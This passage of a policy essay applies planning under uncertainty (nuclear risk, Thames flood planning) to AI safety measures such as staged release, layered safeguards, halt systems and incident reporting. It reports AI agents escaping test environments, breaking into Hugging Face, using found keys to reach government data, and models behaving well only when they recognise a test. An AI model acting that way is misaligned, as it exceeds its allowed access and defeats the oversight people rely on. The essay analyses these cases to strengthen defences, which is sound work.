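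Defenders reasonably object to the comparison because the 1975 study analysed two American reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Operators also improved their plants and training after Three Mile Island, so an average over the whole period may overstate the risk from a reactor today.

The result depends heavily on whether we count accidents or reactors. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years and meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 0.1%. But Fukushima's three meltdowns had one cause, so they weren't independent. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents in total, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. This is good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, though three events are too few to show by how much.

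Counting by accident can make a site with six reactors look no more dangerous than a site with one. PRAs have traditionally analysed one reactor at a time, which leaves out the possibility that an accident at one reactor will make it harder for staff to save another.

### Deciding later on the Thames

Floods in London would be catastrophic, but nobody knows how quickly the sea will rise. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan called Thames Estuary 2100 to deal with this uncertainty. It is one of the best-known examples of adaptive pathways, a method in which planners map out several possible sequences of measures and commit only to the first steps. They also choose in advance what to monitor, so that they know when to take the next step or switch to another sequence.

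Each major step has a decision point, which depends on how long the work takes:

level at which to start = level at which the defence fails − (years needed × expected rise per year).

Suppose a flood barrier works until the sea has risen by 0.9 metres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, work must start when the rise reaches 0.75 metres. At 15 millimetres a year, it must start at 0.45 metres. A planner who expected the slower rate and got the faster one would start at 0.75 metres and have ten years left for a 30-year job. To decide when to start, planners therefore need to estimate how fast the sea could rise while they build, as well as measure how far it has already risen.

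The Thames planners worked mainly with a sea level rise of 0.9 metres by 2100, but they also checked that their pathways could cope with a 2.7-metre increase in the highest water levels, which allowed for stronger storm surges as well as a higher sea. They had lowered this worst case from 4.2 metres after further climate research. They used it to make sure that early measures wouldn't rule out larger ones later, such as a new barrier, and did not build for it immediately.

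The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and it revised the plan in 2023. The main change was an earlier deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, which moved from 2065 to 2050. The barrier is a set of movable gates that protects London from storm surges. As the sea rises, the Agency has to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. Higher riverside walls would reduce the number of closures. The Agency expects to choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier by 2040 and to have it working by 2070.

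The plan has worked as designed so far, in that the Agency monitored the estuary, held a review and brought a deadline forward. The Agency has not yet had to make the plan's most expensive decision, and water levels have not risen fast enough to test the 2.7-metre scenario. The earlier deadline also doesn't ensure that the walls will be raised in time, because many of the riverside defences belong to private landowners, who are responsible for maintaining them and may resist the cost.

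### The same mistakes in different places

Planners in several of these cases judged extremes from a short record. TEPCO began with a wave from 1960, although geologists later found sand from a huge tsunami in the year 869 far inland on the same coast. A longer record would have helped in Japan, but it helped less on the Colorado, where even 1,250 years of tree rings contain no example of the warming now under way. The Thames planners avoided the problem by considering what was physically plausible as well as what had happened before.

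Planners did just as much damage by treating connected failures as independent. RDM would not automatically have corrected this mistake in Texas, because an analyst who sampled demand and outages separately would have simulated few futures in which both were extreme.

Warnings also went to people who had no duty to act on them. The Basin Study included no decisions, Texas left most cold-weather preparation voluntary after 2011, and TEPCO's managers could respond to an alarming calculation by asking for more research. The Thames plan at least makes one agency responsible for the measurements and sets dates for its decisions, though others must pay for some of the work.

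### Do robust plans do better?

Hardly any research compares the results of robust plans with those of ordinary ones. Most evaluations of RDM have tested its displays and procedures in laboratories or workshops, for example by asking whether water managers understand uncertainty better when analysts present it in a certain way. These studies are useful, but better understanding doesn't guarantee that managers will prevent water shortages.

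Better evidence would be hard to collect. Nobody can observe what would have happened on the Colorado River without the 2012 study. Plans often run for 50 years or more, and the disasters they prepare for may not occur in that time. Agencies that choose RDM may also have more money and better staff than those that don't, which would make their plans look good whatever method they used. The Colorado isn't a fair test of the method, because the states never adopted any of the study's four packages as a binding plan.

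Researchers could learn something sooner by testing the methods on historical data. They could give two teams only the data available in 2000, ask one to prepare a robust plan for the Colorado and the other a conventional one, and run both plans against the flows that followed. The test would be too easy if the teams knew a drought was coming, so the organisers would have to disguise the river or choose a less famous one. Even then, the test would show whether a plan could survive an unusually long drought, a danger both teams would already have listed.

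## Which AI policies would hold up against a failure nobody named?

Some AI policies reduce harm whatever its cause, much as lifeboats save passengers whether a ship has hit an iceberg or caught fire. They limit how many people a failure can reach, what a system can do, or how long it can run before someone stops it. Nobody has to predict the failure, but each policy helps only with failures that depend on what it limits, just as lifeboats don't help passengers trapped below deck.

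A policy can also sound general and achieve little. AI Futures' *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and asking at each step what happens next. For example, legal liability for AI developers may change very little if a company must either keep using a system that may be misaligned or lose its lead to a rival. Emergent misalignment is a good scenario for testing general policies, because risk lists had left out the path that led to it. A policy that passes this test could still fail in other scenarios.

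### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to a small group first, watch what happens and widen access gradually. An unexpected failure then affects fewer people, and the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The rule of three gives a rough idea of what each stage achieves. If the first stage has n uses and no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n. If the next stage is ten times as large, that ceiling allows

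3/n × 10n = 30 failures,

however large n is. If each stage is only twice as large as the last, the ceiling allows 6. But growing from 1,000 uses to a billion then takes about 20 steps instead of six, so the developer pays for fewer surprises with a slower release.

This works only if early users resemble later ones. Approved customers who couldn't fine-tune a model would never have revealed emergent misalignment. If the developer had let them fine-tune the model on the developer's own computers, they might have found the problem while the developer could still shut off access. The ceiling also limits the number of failures but not their severity.

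Some failures happen before any release. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted environment during training. Eight days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold a model back, but not that doing so prevented any harm.

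### Limiting what a system can reach

An AI agent with no internet connection can't attack a website over the internet, whatever might have led it to try. The restriction also makes trouble easier to notice. If a training run should have no internet contact, any contact is a warning, even if nobody knows why the model made it.

OpenAI tightened its restrictions after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now requires stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in some training. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

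The restrictions still failed in September, when other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions by finding developer keys online and using them to get Census Bureau data. Limits on access are worth having, but a developer can't assume that a capable model will stay within them.

### Adding up layers of protection

Developers combine several measures because any single one can fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protection through alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxes (sealed computing environments), safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring.

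Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all three at once. The chance becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011, or about one in ninety.

| Arrangement, with each layer failing one time in ten | Chance that every layer fails |
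|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three independent layers, one switched off without anyone noticing | 1 in 100 |
| Three layers and a 1% common cause | 1 in 91 |
| Four layers and a 1% common cause | 1 in 99 |
| Ten layers and a 1% common cause | 1 in 100 |
| Three layers and a 0.5% common cause | 1 in 167 |

Once a common cause dominates, extra layers add almost nothing. Halving the common cause does more good than adding seven layers.

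Testing the layers separately would probably miss the common cause, because each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. Testing them together would show it much more clearly, because all three would fail about 11 times in 1,000 trials instead of once. This works only if the trials can trigger the common cause, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could prevent that.

Safeguards that share the same technology could fail together. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor trained with the same methods as the model it watches may have the same blind spots. A separate monitor would be more useful against emergent misalignment, because a customer who fine-tunes the model can't also alter the monitor. OpenAI designed its networks on a similar principle, so that breaking into one workload or supporting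 service isn't enough to reach the internet.

Layers can also fail without anyone noticing. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap that went unnoticed by the company for eleven months in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Suppose three independent layers each let through 1 in 10 attempts, and one is out of action for eleven months of a year. The average chance that an attempt gets past all of them is then about 1 in 108, although the company's documents would still imply 1 in 1,000. Regular drills in which staff try to get past each layer would shorten such gaps.

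### What can be stopped in 35 seconds?

When the research model escaped containment on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

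In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping models on its research computers. *Control Room* puts the time from a decision to intervene to the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. This design is a sensible response to the September failure.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the halt. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The whole process could take an hour, so cutting the 35 seconds to zero would shorten it by only about 1%, while faster detection could save many minutes. OpenAI now pauses a run automatically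 if its monitors detect contact with the live internet, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

The instruction to pause unless staff can rule out a false alarm suits unfamiliar failures because nobody has to work out the cause first. But something still has to raise the alarm. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A customer's fine-tuned model that recommended muffins made with antifreeze would do none of these in the usual sense. A halt on the developer's computers also can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

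### Will the warning come early enough?

A signpost policy commits people to act when a measured indicator crosses a line, as in the plan for the Thames. It works only if

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act,

where warning time runs from the moment the indicator crosses the line to the moment of harm.

Nobody knows what to measure for a failure they haven't thought of, so the indicator has to be broad. The pace of AI progress is a reasonable choice, because faster progress gives people less time to discover and fix new kinds of failure.

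Anthropic's safety policy includes a signpost of this kind. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing the work (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

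METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR published its own assessment on 5 November, estimating that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

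If the models had crossed the line by 15 July, the company took almost four months to acknowledge it. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be nearly eight months of progress. METR found the risk still low in July, so the delay may have done no harm. A similar delay could matter much more with a more capable model.

The estimate was also imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Suppose safeguards work until models score 100 on some index, scores used to rise by 10 points a year, and better safeguards take a year to build. At the old pace, work on better safeguards has to start when models score 90. Across METR's range, the starting point could be anywhere from 89 down to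 71.

The pace may not stay constant either. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to work about ten times as fast, because computing power for training and experiments hasn't accelerated to match and new ideas keep getting harder to find. She writes that if AI keeps speeding up their work, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the same period. A law or an international agreement that takes three years to prepare would then come too late, even if governments started work on the day of the announcement.

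Outsiders have trouble checking the indicator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic's best tests of AI research tasks have also saturated, so models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. A signpost for AI therefore needs a backup indicator, an outside reviewer with access to the private figures, and a threshold low enough to allow for delay.

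### Learning from other people's surprises

When one developer runs into a failure it didn't anticipate, incident reporting lets the others add it to their lists of known risks. Suppose five developers each run into a certain failure about once every five years. If they share reports, they will all learn about it after about a year on average, instead of five.

Reporting incidents late loses much of this benefit. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities learned of it only in September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. A reporting deadline would help at little expense. The International Health Regulations already require countries to report possible health emergencies within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains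 a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

A common scale is harder to design for AI because new failures may not fit its categories. A form limited to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would have no place for a model that gave murderous advice after being trained on sloppy code. It would help to include a box for behaviour that surprised the developer, even if it harmed nobody. Attackers can also learn methods from public reports, so some details may have to be shared only with other developers and the authorities.

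### Preparing for a crisis without choosing one

Governments often rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain didn't plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should ask which abilities would be useful in many different AI crises.

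Their method starts with four kinds of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then list abilities a government might need, such as containing models already in use. Assessors judge whether each ability applies to a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others.

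A government can then apply its own rule for choosing. One rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another counts only those that could decisively stop the crisis. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. But mobilising institutions could decisively stop the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models already in use, so good coordination may help in almost every crisis but rarely be enough to end it.

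The researchers assessed only 13 of their 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each, so the rankings are illustrative. Still, it is worth taking seriously that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. One missing ability can ruin the response, whereas layers of protection need only one layer to succeed. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 abilities ready, independently of the others, its chance of having them all would be only 28%.

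This approach covers a wider range of crises than a ranked list, but it still depends on the scenarios people write. American emergency planners once used a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed their list of needs. Choosing the features in advance makes such a bias easier to see. The main reason to expect the method to help with unlisted failures is that a crisis outside the four threats might still call for the same abilities.

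Many of these abilities belong to companies, not governments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what organisations would do together if prevention failed. It proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority in charge could then spot gaps, such as two companies each relying on the other to cut off a rogue agent. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act.

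Developers have good reasons to resist. The companies that slow down or keep staff on standby pay for readiness that benefits everyone. A published plan also gives them less room to negotiate. Competition law may be another obstacle, since recent calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development have contributed to an antitrust lawsuit. An agreement to share warnings and emergency contacts would still help, and it should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products.

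Two RAND papers extend the idea to whole countries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack, whatever safety devices people add. Jackson expects AI agents to increase complexity and speed, and advises countries to pursue the largest net benefit from AI instead of the fastest gains.

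Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first started, when each has a net total of 480 units, and is ahead from then on. This assumes both countries survive their accidents.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a way to reduce the danger that a race towards artificial general intelligence leads to conflict. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. But a rival could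 see these military preparations as a threat, so the strategy might create some of the instability it is meant to prevent.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also argued for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capability grows. If so, institutions have some time to adapt, though they may have much less if the pace of research keeps doubling.

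### When a precaution does more harm than good

Delay has a downside even if nothing goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

A break-even calculation is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of the unlisted risk. Suppose a month's delay for extra testing costs a developer and its customers $200 million, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. Often nobody will know whether the testing is likely to achieve that, but it is a narrower question to argue about than whether to be cautious.

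People and AI systems can also evade a precaution. If one developer pauses, its rivals can continue. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. A strict limit on hosted models could push customers towards downloadable models, which no developer can switch off.

Some precautions create new dangers. A central halt system is a common cause of failure, because one mistake or one intruder could stop everything connected to it. A sudden stop mostly wastes time on research computers, but if an AI agent is balancing a power grid, it could cause the blackout that the halt was meant to prevent. Such an agent needs a safe state to return to, such as handing control to human operators, before anyone installs the halt system.

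Worst-case reasoning can forbid every option. Releasing a model could lead to a catastrophe by some path nobody has imagined. Withholding it could too, if people then lacked a tool they needed to stop an epidemic. A developer who considers only the first possibility will never release anything, and one who considers both will have no way to choose. The rule McInerney and colleagues used for climate policy avoids this by giving some weight to the average result.

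Resilience has a stricter limit, because it helps only when recovery is possible. Hospitals can restore their records after a cyberattack, but no recovery plan helps after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for existential risks. For these risks, the most useful general policies keep decisions reversible, for example by holding a model on the developer's own computers.

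### Should known threats come first?

The case for dealing with named threats before spending on threats nobody has identified is strong. A developer can test whether a new filter stops requests for nerve agents, but not whether a crisis plan will help with something nobody imagined. The disasters in Texas, at Fukushima and on the Colorado River all came from dangers that someone had already pointed out. Much of the trouble with AI agents in 2026 did too, since researchers had warned for years that agents might exceed their instructions or break out of a test environment.

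Suppose a developer has $10 million to spend. It could cut a listed risk from 0.003 a year to 0.001, or buy general measures that reduce every risk by a fifth. If U is the unlisted risk, the general measures do more good when

0.2 × (0.003 + U) > 0.002,

which means that U must be above 0.007. A developer who doubts that it is so high should fix the listed risk first.

The next $10 million may be better spent on general measures. Suppose the listed risk is down to 0.001 and another round of work on it would remove only 0.0005. General measures would then be better if the unlisted risk, U, was above 0.0015. As developers use up the cheap fixes for known threats, a smaller unlisted risk is enough to justify general measures.

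This is a good rule when a developer can spend the money in either order. It doesn't work for open release, because any general protection that depends on controlling the model has to be applied before people download the model, even if known threats still need work.
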